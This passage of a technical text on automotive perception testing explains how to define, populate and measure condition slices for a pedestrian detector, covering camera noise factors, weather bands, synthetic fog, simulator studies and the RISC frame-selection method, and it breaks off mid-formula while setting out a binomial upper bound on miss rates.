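The third kind of list concerns the camera itself. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 noise factors. The proposal by Shahbeigi and colleagues, described earlier, turns these factors into condition sets. It is a position paper whose process has not been tested, and its expert judgements only illustrate how that process would work.

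First, experts decide which factors matter for the task. They keep a factor if it changes the brightness, colour or position of pixels, and drop it if it only slows the camera or loses frames. This leaves 22 factors in the York example. Lost frames still matter if a car must detect a pedestrian in four out of five frames, so another requirement has to cover them.

Next, the experts give each factor two or three discrete states. For example, a sensor is either in its proper place or misplaced, and a lens scratch is absent, low or high. They also record dependencies, such as factors that occur together or exclude each other, so they can remove impossible combinations. Finally, they list every remaining combination of states within each of the five families. Each row of the resulting grid is a set of conditions under which the performance requirement must hold.

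| Family | Factors | Example | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | 5 | impure lens material | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | low illumination | 12 |
| System interaction | 4 | windscreen distortion | 24 |
| Total | 22 | | 252 |

The environment family, for instance, has two states for sensor saturation, three for temperature and two for illumination, and 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Taken separately, the five families give 252 rows. Crossing every row of each family with every row of the others would give

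72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568

or about 80 million condition sets.

The dependencies reduce these numbers very little. Only the usage family shrinks, from 144 combinations to 108, which is exactly the number left if a vehicle impact always leaves the sensor misplaced. The other four families contain every possible combination. The paper's table also links lens scratches to obstructions, but the third row of its usage grid has a scratch and no obstruction. Keeping that row is sensible, because two faults that often occur together can still occur separately. Such a link is better used to estimate how common a row is than to delete it.

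Keeping the families apart makes the grid manageable but limits which factors it can combine. Only 40 of the 231 possible pairs among the 22 factors lie within one family. If each grid assumes that the other four families are normal, the 252 rows never combine low illumination with a scratched lens, even though a scratch can spread the glare of oncoming headlights across the image. They also cannot represent the link the researchers draw between a vibrating mounting and a misplaced sensor, since these belong to different families.

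The grid also needs editing before use. It has no row for rain, fog or snow, so it can only supplement a taxonomy of operating conditions. It includes malicious attacks among the system interactions. If the safety case treats attacks separately, removing them cuts that family from 24 rows to 12.

### Cutting a continuous condition into bands

Many of the factors on these lists vary continuously, so someone has to choose where one slice ends and the next begins. Verbal labels alone are a poor way to set these boundaries. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a scratch as "low" if perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. Under these definitions, no detector could meet a requirement to work with a "high" scratch, and improving the detector would change which scratches belong in the slice. The boundaries could instead be based on a scratch's width and the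 share of the lens it covers, which do not depend on the model.

Physical units are safer, but a rainfall rate depends on the period and area over which it is averaged, and BSI asks for both. If rain falls at 30 mm an hour for ten minutes and then stops, the average over the hour is 5 mm an hour, which would class a heavy shower as moderate. The shorter period is the relevant one because a detector has to cope with the rain falling at the time.

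The standard bands are also unrelated to detector performance. The rain limits of 2.5 and 7.6 mm an hour are 0.1 and 0.3 inches, the values American weather observers use to separate light, moderate and heavy rain. BSI's heavy band runs from 7.6 to 50 mm an hour, so a tester could fill it with recordings at 8 mm and report a good result for heavy rain. A requirement can prevent this by also specifying how much of the data must come from the upper part of the band. BSI's low-light band similarly groups different conditions. It includes a gloomy winter afternoon and usually a lit street at midnight, which typically has several lux of ambient light. Classing the lit street as low light rather than "night" happens to separate the two kinds of darkness in which emergency braking performed so differently.

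Better limits come from the task. For fog, BSI uses the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the range is V, the share of light that survives over a distance d is

0.05^(d/V)

For a pedestrian 50 metres away, 86% of the light gets through the fog when visibility is 1 km, 47% at 200 metres, 22% at 100 metres and 5% at 50 metres. A boundary at 1 km would therefore be of little use to the crossing car's engineers, while boundaries at 200, 100 and 50 metres would separate very different conditions. The same fog band is much harder at night on an unlit road, because the headlight beam has to cross the fog in both directions. When visibility is 100 metres, only 5% of the light then survives, instead of 22% by day.

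Optical range applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A car with lidar or radar needs other measures of the same fog, and possibly other slice boundaries.

A change in how the car drives is another reason to separate slices. The ISO draft gives the example of a car limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so the detector's task differs between the two speed limits, and results from a slice that mixed them would be hard to interpret.

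In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set limits for image changes by measuring how much change people can tolerate. They started with 50 artificial transformations and used the CV-HAZOP checklist to identify 45 that correspond to real hazards. They then dropped those without a continuous range and kept one for each checklist entry, which left eight, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in the altered images.

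To compare severity between pictures, the researchers used a score of visual change that starts at 0 for no visible harm and approaches 1 as the image loses its information. For artificial frost, they put the limit of human tolerance at 0.84. The score avoids a problem with software settings, where the same brightening helps a dark image but harms a bright one. However, nobody can look up how often a visual change of 0.84 occurs on the road, so engineers still need to link the score to a physical measurement before they can estimate exposure.

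The way performance changes with severity can also help the engineer set slice boundaries. If the miss rate stays level up to 20 mm of rain an hour and then climbs steeply, 20 mm an hour is a natural boundary. The engineer should choose the boundary on development data and fix it before the final test. Otherwise, they could easily move it until both slices pass.

### Narrow slices, overlapping slices and pairs

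Every extra boundary leaves fewer samples in each slice. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 20% appear at night, 10% in rain and 15% partly hidden. If these conditions occur independently, the slice that combines all three has

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 30 pedestrians

and one extra miss changes its miss rate by more than three percentage points. Splitting the rain into three equal bands would leave ten pedestrians in each. A slice is too narrow if the engineers cannot collect enough data to judge it, or if they would treat it in exactly the same way as its neighbour. It is too broad if it combines conditions with clearly different miss rates, such as lit and unlit roads.

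Conditions that a slice's definition does not fix should vary freely within it. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations, because this captures low-level details that no ODD specifies. A night slice recorded on one street covers only a narrow range of night conditions, even if it contains a thousand pedestrians.

Slices can safely overlap if each has its own limit, and engineers can calculate totals from a separate, non-overlapping division of the data. A slice that combines two conditions is often more useful than a slice for either condition alone. If both the night slice and the rain slice fail, engineers can use the combined slice to check whether rainy nights alone are responsible.

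Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, but testing every pair of conditions is usually affordable. Software testers call this pairwise coverage. Take four factors with three states each, which have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The following nine recording sessions contain every pair of states from any two factors:

| Session | Light | Rain | Pedestrian | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | fully visible | clean |
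| 2 | day | light | partly hidden | dirty |
| 3 | day | heavy | mostly hidden | scratched |
| 4 | lit night | none | partly hidden | scratched |
| 5 | lit night | light | mostly hidden | clean |
| 6 | lit night | heavy | fully visible | dirty |
| 7 | unlit night | none | mostly hidden | dirty |
| 8 | unlit night | light | fully visible | scratched |
| 9 | unlit night | heavy | partly hidden | clean |

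The reduction in rows grows with the number of factors. Covering all combinations of the 22 York factors would take 80 million rows. Covering all pairs takes at least nine, and standard software would probably find a set of about 20. That set would include the combination of a scratched lens and low light, which the separate grids leave out.

Pairwise coverage works well in software, where one run often exposes a faulty pair of settings. But a detector fails only some of the time, so each session has to contain many pedestrians. Some dangerous combinations also involve three factors. For example, the nine sessions never include a mostly hidden pedestrian in heavy rain on an unlit road. If the analysis of the vehicle suggests this is a serious hazard, the engineer has to add it by hand.

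### When a slice measures two things

A slice can have a clear definition and plenty of data and still mislead. Suppose a company records by day in two cities but at night only in city B, and measures these invented miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| City A | 4% | no data |
| City B | 9% | 12% |

If half the daytime pedestrians come from each city, the day slice has a miss rate of 6.5% and the night slice 12%. Of the 5.5 percentage point difference, 3 points are the effect of darkness within city B, and the other 2.5 arise because city B is harder even in daylight. Statisticians call this confounding. More night recordings from city B would make the 12% more precise but would not separate the two causes.

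Whether this matters depends on what the engineers want to know. If the cars will operate at night only in city B, 12% is a fair estimate. But the engineers can't use it to support a claim about nights in city A, and it could lead the company to spend money on better headlights when the larger problem is something about city B, perhaps its crowded pavements.

The comparison within city B is a simple matched comparison, in which the samples agree on everything recorded except the condition of interest. Some datasets make matching easier. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues mention Oxford RobotCar, whose makers drove the same route through Oxford throughout the year. The buildings and the road stay the same, but pedestrians wear heavier coats in winter and may be more numerous in summer, and matching can't remove those differences unless somebody has recorded them.

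Engineers have more control if they can change one factor and keep the scene the same. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline* (2026), researchers processed raw night images with 21 different settings for gain, noise filtering, edge enhancement and other steps. The street and the people are the same in every version, so a difference in detection can come only from the processing. This approach is easy for anything that happens after the sensor captures the light. Changing the rain or darkness requires a simulator or a test track, and both introduce other differences.

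Changing one factor at a time can also miss a combined effect. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians on a dry day, 5% on a wet day and 6% on a dry night. Adding the two increases to the dry-day rate predicts 8% for a wet night, but the real figure could be 20% if headlights reflect from the wet road. Finding this out requires measuring the miss rate on wet nights.

The nine sessions listed earlier avoid some of this confounding. Each kind of light occurs once with each level of rain, each degree of occlusion and each state of the lens, so a different mix of these three conditions does not distort a comparison between day and unlit night. Pairs of conditions are not balanced in this way. Heavy rain on an unlit road occurs only in session 9, with a clean lens and a partly hidden pedestrian, so it would be unclear which of these conditions caused a poor result there.

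### Which slices to keep

The lists will produce far more candidates than anyone can test. A usable slice matters to a hazard, can be recognised in data, can be populated with enough samples, and leads to an action if the model does badly on it. Four candidates for the crossing car show how the test works:

| Candidate | Matters to a hazard? | Recognisable? | Can be populated? | Leads to an action? |
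|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian within 50 m on an unlit road | yes, the car may not stop | yes, from a light sensor and a map | yes, with night drives | yes, a lower speed or an infrared camera |
| Camera with aged electronics | yes | from service records, seldom from the image | with old cameras or in a laboratory | yes, earlier replacement |
| Camera between two parallel mirrors | hardly | yes | yes, if staged | no |
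| Pedestrians the detector finds difficult | yes | only after running the detector | yes | not until someone finds the cause |

The mirrors do appear on the 2017 checklist, where they make sense for indoor scenes. Like the "high" scratch, the fourth candidate fails because its definition depends on the model under test.

Whether a slice matters depends on how the model's errors on it affect the car's behavior. Abrecht and colleagues consider a new design of road sign that requires the car to stop. If the model mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still behaves correctly. A slice for new signs that the model overlooks would therefore take priority over a slice for that confusion.

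A candidate slice that matters but has no data should stay on the list as a known gap. Laboratory tests can sometimes supply the missing data. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) covers newly developed laboratory methods for testing sensor noise factors, which could help with faults that take years to appear on the road. If no method produces usable data, the manufacturer can exclude the condition from the ODD, provided the car can detect when it occurs.

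## Getting data and labels for each slice

Each slice needs sensor recordings of its condition, with ground truth and tags. These can come from several sources, which differ in cost, in what engineers can control, and in how the data can be misleading.

| Source | What engineers control | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on the road | place and time, but not the weather | driving, waiting and labelling | labellers overlook people hidden by fog or darkness |
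| Recording on a test track | rain, fog and the position of every dummy | use of the facility | artificial rain differs from the setting and from real rain |
| Altering clear images | type and severity of the corruption | computing | side effects of the real condition are missing |
| Simulator | the whole scene | building scenes and running many combinations | simplified images and weather |
| Generative editing | the scene, within what the generator has learned | training data and computing | the model may rely on different evidence than in real images |
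| Searching existing recordings | which frames to keep | tagging and checking | the search finds only what its tags can recognise |

### Recording real conditions

Road recordings capture real weather, but engineers cannot schedule rain or reproduce it with the same intensity and traffic, as Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*. Real bad-weather test sets therefore tend to be small. Foggy Driving, a set of real images in fog, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Fog also keeps people off the streets, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) observe in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, so foggy frames contain fewer pedestrians than clear ones.

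Labelling is harder too, because fog hides pedestrians from the labellers. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand in fog, the labellers see 80 of them, and the detector finds 72 of those 80. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate is 28% if the detector also misses the other 20. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses artificial fog partly because real fog is hard to label reliably in three dimensions. Real datasets also typically lack the visibility readings needed to sort images into bands at 200, 100 and 50 metres, so a car that records fog for this purpose should carry a visibility sensor.

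Conditions can also change quickly during a recording. In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) tested a cone detector on laps recorded around a track marked out with cones. The detector, which was trained on images from the track, reached an mAP of 0.639 in the late afternoon, 0.273 at sunset, 0.043 at dusk and 0.010 at night. The first and last of these recordings were only 20 minutes apart. An "evening" slice would mix frames where the detector is usable with frames where it detects almost nothing, so each frame needs its own light reading.

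On a test track, engineers can switch on the rain and know exactly where the dummy pedestrian stands, which removes most of the labelling problem. However, the rain often differs from the setting. Xia and colleagues report measurements from two European facilities:

| Facility | Setting (mm per hour) | Measured (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 / 25 / 50 | 8.7 / 17.4 / 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 / 50 / 101 / 175 | 19 / 39 / 83 / 139 |

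A detector that passes at CARISSMA's 50 mm setting has passed in only about 31 mm of rain an hour. The upper part of BSI's heavy rain band, which ends at 50 mm an hour, is still untested.

Drop size matters as well as the amount of water. In one lidar experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a target returned fewer points as the artificial rain increased, but the number partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed this to nozzle changes that altered the drops and the spray. Xia and colleagues measured rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area and found that it varied across the area even at a single setting. They recommend describing each test by the rain along the path being tested, which is more useful than the number on the control panel.

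### Adding fog to clear images

Altering existing images is much cheaper. Most physical models of fog in camera images use Koschmieder's law, which gives the new brightness I of each pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, A is the fog's brightness, and t is the share of light that gets through the fog, 0.05^(d/V), as in the earlier calculation for the crossing.

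For example, a pedestrian with a brightness of 40 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 120, both 50 metres away, in fog with a brightness of 200. At a visibility of 100 metres, t is 0.22. The pedestrian's brightness becomes 164 and the wall's 182, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 18.

Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog software applies this law to ordinary driving images. A neural network estimates the distance at each pixel, and the software estimates the fog's brightness from the most distant parts of the image. It can also alter matching lidar data. The street and the people stay the same, so testers can compare the same pedestrian at several visibility levels and reuse the original labels.

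The formula changes only the air, though. The cars' fog lamps are still off, the road is still dry, and the pavement is as busy as on a clear day. Reusing the labels also causes the opposite problem from real fog, because they include people no camera could see. If visibility is 20 metres, less than a millionth of the light from a pedestrian 100 metres away reaches the camera. Testers should not count that pedestrian as a miss, so they need a distance limit or a separate category for people hidden by the fog.

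### Whether artificial results predict real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or person to every pixel. They took more than 20 networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on ACDC, a dataset of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3 of 5.

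They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the networks. A correlation of 1 means the real scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the artificial ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
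| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. The snow result supports this. The fog result is much weaker support, because a correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the real scores. The ImageNet-C fog does not vary with distance, so fog made with Koschmieder's law might be a better proxy. The night comparison was unlikely to work because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

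The 15 corruptions include pixelation and JPEG compression, which have nothing to do with weather, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Much of the high average correlation therefore probably reflects general quality, with better networks coping better with almost any change to the image. Such a correlation would help a buyer choose between networks but would give little information about how well a network handles fog in particular.

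Even if detectors' miss rates in artificial and real fog were perfectly correlated, the rates themselves could differ too much to check a requirement using artificial fog alone. Suppose three detectors miss 4%, 6% and 8% of pedestrians in artificial fog and 12%, 18% and 24% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but all three detectors would meet a 10% limit in artificial fog and exceed it in real fog.

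Mohamed and Huang's results show that detectors can score much lower on real fog than on artificial fog. They trained one detector on images with fog of a single density and another on images with mixed densities. On artificial fog with a visibility of 150 metres, both reached an mAP of about 0.319. On real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, they scored 0.063 and 0.059, slightly below the 0.065 of a detector trained only on clear images. Part of this fivefold drop must come from the change of location and equipment. A detector trained on other foggy images from the same dataset reached 0.255, so much better performance on the real images was possible.

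More realistic-looking artificial fog did not clearly produce better detectors. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of artificially fogged images, and the participants judged the Clear2Fog version more realistic than an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when the researchers pre-trained detectors on each kind of fog and then trained them further on real fog, the detectors reached an mAP of 0.279 with the older method's lighting model and 0.272 with the best Clear2Fog version. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. The experiment concerned training, but it also gives testers reason to be cautious about judging artificial images by eye.

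Statistical checks on appearance have the same limitation. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, keeps selected image statistics of its artificial rain and snow within the range found in real weather. The paper states that this does not show whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

Fursa and colleagues matched the detector's score instead. They sprayed water on a camera lens and found that the heaviest droplets reduced mAP from 0.793 to 0.587. They could then strengthen artificial droplets on clear images until the score fell by the same amount. This works well for their purpose, which was to test the planning software that receives the detections. It is less useful for testing detectors, because it requires the real data that artificial droplets were meant to replace, and a setting that matches one detector may not match another.

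On this evidence, engineers can use artificial corruptions to look for weaknesses and, with some caution, to compare versions of a model. A pass in artificial fog should count for little towards a numerical requirement for real fog until engineers have compared the same detector's miss rates in both. *SSP* (2026), which evaluates driving models on synthetic, simulated and physical inputs, similarly recommends synthetic data for large-scale screening and physical data for confirmation. Its ranking of the three kinds of input differed between its two scenarios, so a correction factor measured in one scenario may be wrong in another. Datasets such as *S2R-Bench* (2025), which collects real sensor anomalies and weather for comparison with simulated data, should make these checks easier.

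### Stop signs in a simulator

A simulator gives engineers control over the whole scene and supplies the ground truth automatically. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards institute NIST, uses the driving simulator CARLA to combine bad weather with obstructed stop signs.

Their first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun, each at three levels. They tested each combination with no obstruction and with each of three objects that obscured the sign to different degrees, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios covered more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs.

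The simulated car approaches at 30 mph (48 km/h). For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the researchers calculate

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

With a reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), this comes to about 26 metres, and the tests use 25.55 metres.

Each of five detectors gives a probability that the sign is there. The researchers set any probability below 0.20 to zero, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five values. The perception system performs safely if the mean reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and stays above that level. The standard deviation measures how much the detectors disagree, which the researchers treat as an indicator of sensitivity to the conditions.

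Many scenarios passed. Among the weather settings, thick fog and a low sun did the most damage. Four scenarios from the first set, all with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, show the effect of adding bad weather to an obstruction:

| Weather | Mean probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rainy night | about 0 | 12.6 m |
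| Rainy day | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance alone accounts for most of the delay, and the weather adds only one or two metres. Too little of the sign may have been visible until the car was close. In that case a better detector wouldn't help much, and the remedy would be a lower speed or a map that includes the sign.

Weather made a larger difference when the researchers changed the colour, texture and contrast of the sign. The mean probability at the stopping distance fell from about 0.40 in clear weather to 0.02 with thick fog and a low sun.

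Disagreement between detectors is an unreliable measure of robustness, because all five can fail together. If every detector gives a probability of zero, the standard deviation is zero, as it is when all five give a probability of one, so Vassilev and colleagues read the standard deviation alongside the mean. But the mean can hide the failure of a single detector. If four detectors give 0.95 and the fifth gives 0, the mean is 0.76 and the scenario passes, although a car using only the fifth detector would miss the sign. A manufacturer therefore has to test the detector it intends to install.

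The test was also too lenient in the rain, because the researchers used the dry stopping distance of 25.55 metres throughout. Their formula gives 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and 29 metres even with 0.6, the highest value they list for wet or icy asphalt. A scenario in the rain could therefore pass even if the car couldn't stop in time.

In two drives with a real car, a person standing in front of the sign partly hid it. At 25 mph (40 km/h), all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 mph, the mean passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres away, before recovering. These drives confirm that obstruction can delay or interrupt detection on a real road, but they did not test the simulated fog and rain. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies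 weather, is not photorealistic and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera.

Simulated images can make a detector look worse as well as better. Fursa and colleagues built a copy of their track in another simulator, Gazebo, and tested their detector, which they had trained only on real images. In good conditions, its mAP fell from 0.793 on real images to 0.715 on simulated ones. The gap stayed at seven or eight points as they added droplets or moderate dimming, so they suggest using the simulated score as a lower bound on real performance. Engineers would have to establish that bound again for any other combination of detector and track.

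### Generated versions of real scenes

Generative models can make a simulated scene more realistic or redraw a clear street as a foggy one. They are promising where neither a simple formula nor a simulator produces convincing images. But as Fursa and colleagues note, a model that learns weather from examples is limited to the conditions in its training data, so a shortage of thick-fog images limits the generator too. Engineers also have to check that the generator has not moved or removed a pedestrian, because the old labels would then be wrong.

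A subtler problem is that a perception model may give the same answer on a real image and its generated counterpart for different reasons. A network that predicts the steering angle might use the lane markings in the real image and an odd pattern in the sky in the generated one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. For each image, they search for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that change form a map of the evidence the network relies on, and they compare the maps for the real and generated images.

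They tested ten image generators with one steering network and two networks that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Similarity in appearance or outputs was at most weakly and inconsistently related to similarity in the maps. The maps are approximate, the generators reproduced existing scenes without changing the weather, and none of the networks detected pedestrians. Even so, the result is a good reason not to accept a generated fog slice merely because the detector's outputs look right on a few paired images. If the detector relies on different evidence in the real and generated images, its agreement on those pairs may not extend to new scenes.

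### Searching existing recordings with RISC

A manufacturer with a test fleet may already have recordings of the conditions it needs, but it still has to find them. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, by Hüger (2026) of the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, describes a complete procedure for this, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). In a demonstration on 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), RISC selects 200 for closer inspection.

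The procedure starts by giving a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, a description of a camera-based pedestrian detector for German cities and prompting it for 15 to 25 slices, each with a reason, typical failures and a simple way to recognise it. A reviewer then keeps only the slices that suit the available signals. The reviewer removed one suggestion, pedestrians at crossings, because no simple signal could identify it reliably. This is a sensible use of a language model because a person checks every suggestion, but the review cannot reveal anything that both the model and the reviewer missed.

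Each remaining slice receives a weight according to the rule

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is how bad a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. Detectability is how easily the model should cope with the condition. Harder conditions get more weight. The weights are engineering judgements. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of all the slices it belongs to.

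Tags that take little compute then assign frames to slices. Brightness, contrast and sharpness identify night, glare and blur. The other three tags come from the boxes drawn by YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector that is also the model under test. RISC ranks the frames by risk score and keeps the top 200. The table converts Hüger's percentages into numbers of frames.

| Slice | Cheap tag | Weight | In all 1,000 frames | In 200 random frames | In 200 RISC frames |
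|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | detected person close to a detected vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
| Night | dark image | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | small detected box | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd | number of detected people | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Blur | low sharpness | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

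RISC found every frame tagged as a possible occlusion but dropped all three frames with glare. A frame with glare alone scores 0.11, while frames with small pedestrians score 0.15, and there were more than enough of those to fill the remaining places. Requiring a minimum number of frames for each slice would prevent this, and Hüger suggests such quotas for future work.

The blur tag marks the least sharp 10% of frames, so the blur slice would contain 100 of the 1,000 frames even if every image were sharp. Hüger attributes blur's low weight to its rarity in the data, but blur is far more common there than night, which has almost four times the weight.

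### Testing the headline result

Hüger's main result concerns the "critical failure discovery rate", the share of selected frames that belong to at least one risk slice and in which the detector misses at least one pedestrian. The rate was 34.0% for random selection, 35.0% for a simple set of hand-written rules and 98.5% for RISC.

Most of this increase follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no risk slice, so they cannot count as critical failures however many pedestrians the detector misses in them. Only the other 366 can count, so random selection could average at most 36.6%. RISC picks its 200 frames from those 366 and can reach 100%.

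A fairer comparison looks only at frames that can count. Let q be the share of these frames in which the detector misses somebody:

random selection: 0.366 × q = 0.340, so q ≈ 0.93

RISC: 1 × q = 0.985

Picking 200 of the 366 frames at random would therefore have given a rate of about 93%. On this estimate, the risk weights contribute about 6 points of the 64.5-point increase, and the rest comes from leaving out frames the measure cannot count. The estimate is rough because a random sample of 200 may contain somewhat more or fewer than 73 frames from the risk slices.

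The detector is also too weak on these images for the experiment to show much about whether the ranking finds harder frames. It missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random set. The frames chosen by the hand-written rules contain more than nine labelled pedestrians on average, so a detector this weak will miss at least one in almost every frame. A detector that missed 5% of pedestrians would provide a much better test.

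Recall was higher on the supposedly harder set than on the random frames, at 12.7% compared with 4.5%. This is because a frame can be tagged as containing a small pedestrian, a crowd or a possible occlusion only if the detector has already found at least one person in it. Suppose there are 100 frames with ten pedestrians each, and the detector finds two people in each of 40 frames and nobody in the other 60. Recall is 8% over all the frames but 20% over the 40 that can be tagged. Hüger gives essentially this explanation and warns against interpreting the higher recall as better robustness.

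If the detector misses everyone in a frame that is not dark, blurred or full of glare, the frame scores zero and RISC leaves it out. The search therefore excludes many of the detector's worst failures. In a labelled dataset such as ZOD, testers can avoid this by taking pedestrian sizes from the human-drawn boxes. For unlabelled recordings, they could get the sizes from lidar or a different, more accurate detector, then check a sample of the tags by hand and correct the results for wrong tags.

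### Reporting where the data are thin

The most useful part of RISC may be its rule for reporting. Testers still publish the result for each slice, but they state where there is too little data to support a conclusion. Applied to Hüger's experiment, such a report could read:

- Small or distant pedestrians: 166 frames with 2,210 labelled pedestrians, of whom the detector found 13.5%.
- Night: 2 frames, too few to estimate a miss rate.
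- Glare: no frames selected, so no result.

Without the last two lines, a reader could easily assume that 200 frames chosen for their risk included a fair test of night driving. Hüger does not set a minimum number of frames, so testers need a statistical rule for deciding when a slice has enough data. Testers should also report where the tags came from and whether the images are real, altered or simulated, because a thousand frames of artificial fog would otherwise look like better evidence than a hundred frames of real fog.

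Even the 13.5% is not an estimate for small pedestrians in general. RISC chose those frames for their high scores, so they contain more crowds and nearby vehicles than the slice as a whole. The 200 frames are useful for finding failures to investigate, but measuring the miss rate on a slice requires a separate random sample of all its frames.

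## Measuring a slice and stating the uncertainty

A miss rate of 5% could come from one miss in 20 samples or 1,000 misses in 20,000, and the two results support very different claims. To interpret a slice result, testers have to decide what counts as one sample and then calculate how far the true miss rate might be above the measured one.

### Frames, pedestrians and encounters

Testers can count frames, individual pedestrians within a frame, or encounters. An encounter is the car's whole approach to one pedestrian.

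The miss rate per frame doesn't show whether misses are spread across many approaches or concentrated in a few. Suppose a car makes 100 approaches, each to a single pedestrian, and records 30 frames of each. The detector misses the pedestrian in 300 of the 3,000 frames, so its miss rate per frame is 10%. If every approach contains three scattered misses, a car that tolerates short gaps in detection will stop every time. But if all 300 misses fall in the same ten approaches, the detector never finds ten of the pedestrians.

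Pai works through the relationship between the two rates for an aircraft system that watches for No Entry signs while a plane taxis. The system receives 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the detector finds it in at least six. The safety analysis allows a probability of failure of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. From this, Pai derives a limit of 10% on the miss rate per image. If misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm a sign is then

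P(7 or more misses in 12 images) ≈ 0.00005

which is well within the allowance. A limit of 10% looks surprisingly lax, and it is enough only because of the independence assumption. A detector that missed one sign in ten in all 12 images, and found the others every time, would also have a miss rate of 10% per image. The system would then fail at 10% of signs, 500 times the allowed rate.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming they are is acceptable for deriving the requirement, though not for verifying it. The per-image limit is therefore a useful development target, but verification still requires testing whole approaches.

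How long a perception system misses an object matters, as well as how often. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error. Their simulations therefore vary both how often the system misses a vehicle and for how long. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres during a 0.1-second gap in detection and 28 metres during a two-second gap.

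Counting failed encounters requires a rule for what counts as a failure. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, counts a whole run as a failure if the perception system misses an obstacle at any time step. That rule would be too strict for the crossing car, which ignores single-frame changes. Under it, a detector with an independent 1% chance of missing the obstacle in each frame would fail 26% of 30-frame approaches.

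A better rule for the crossing car is that the detector must find the pedestrian before the car comes within stopping distance of the pedestrian, and must not then lose them for longer than the car can tolerate. The second condition is needed because detections can disappear, as they did in the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues, and a test that recorded only the first detection would miss this.

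Conditions can also change during an approach, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Testers should decide in advance which moment determines the slice, such as when the car is 50 metres away.

### An upper bound on the miss rate

Suppose testers draw n independent encounters at random from a slice, and the detector fails in x of them. The measured miss rate is x/n, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. The exact binomial upper bound is the miss rate p at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

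Σ C(n,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x

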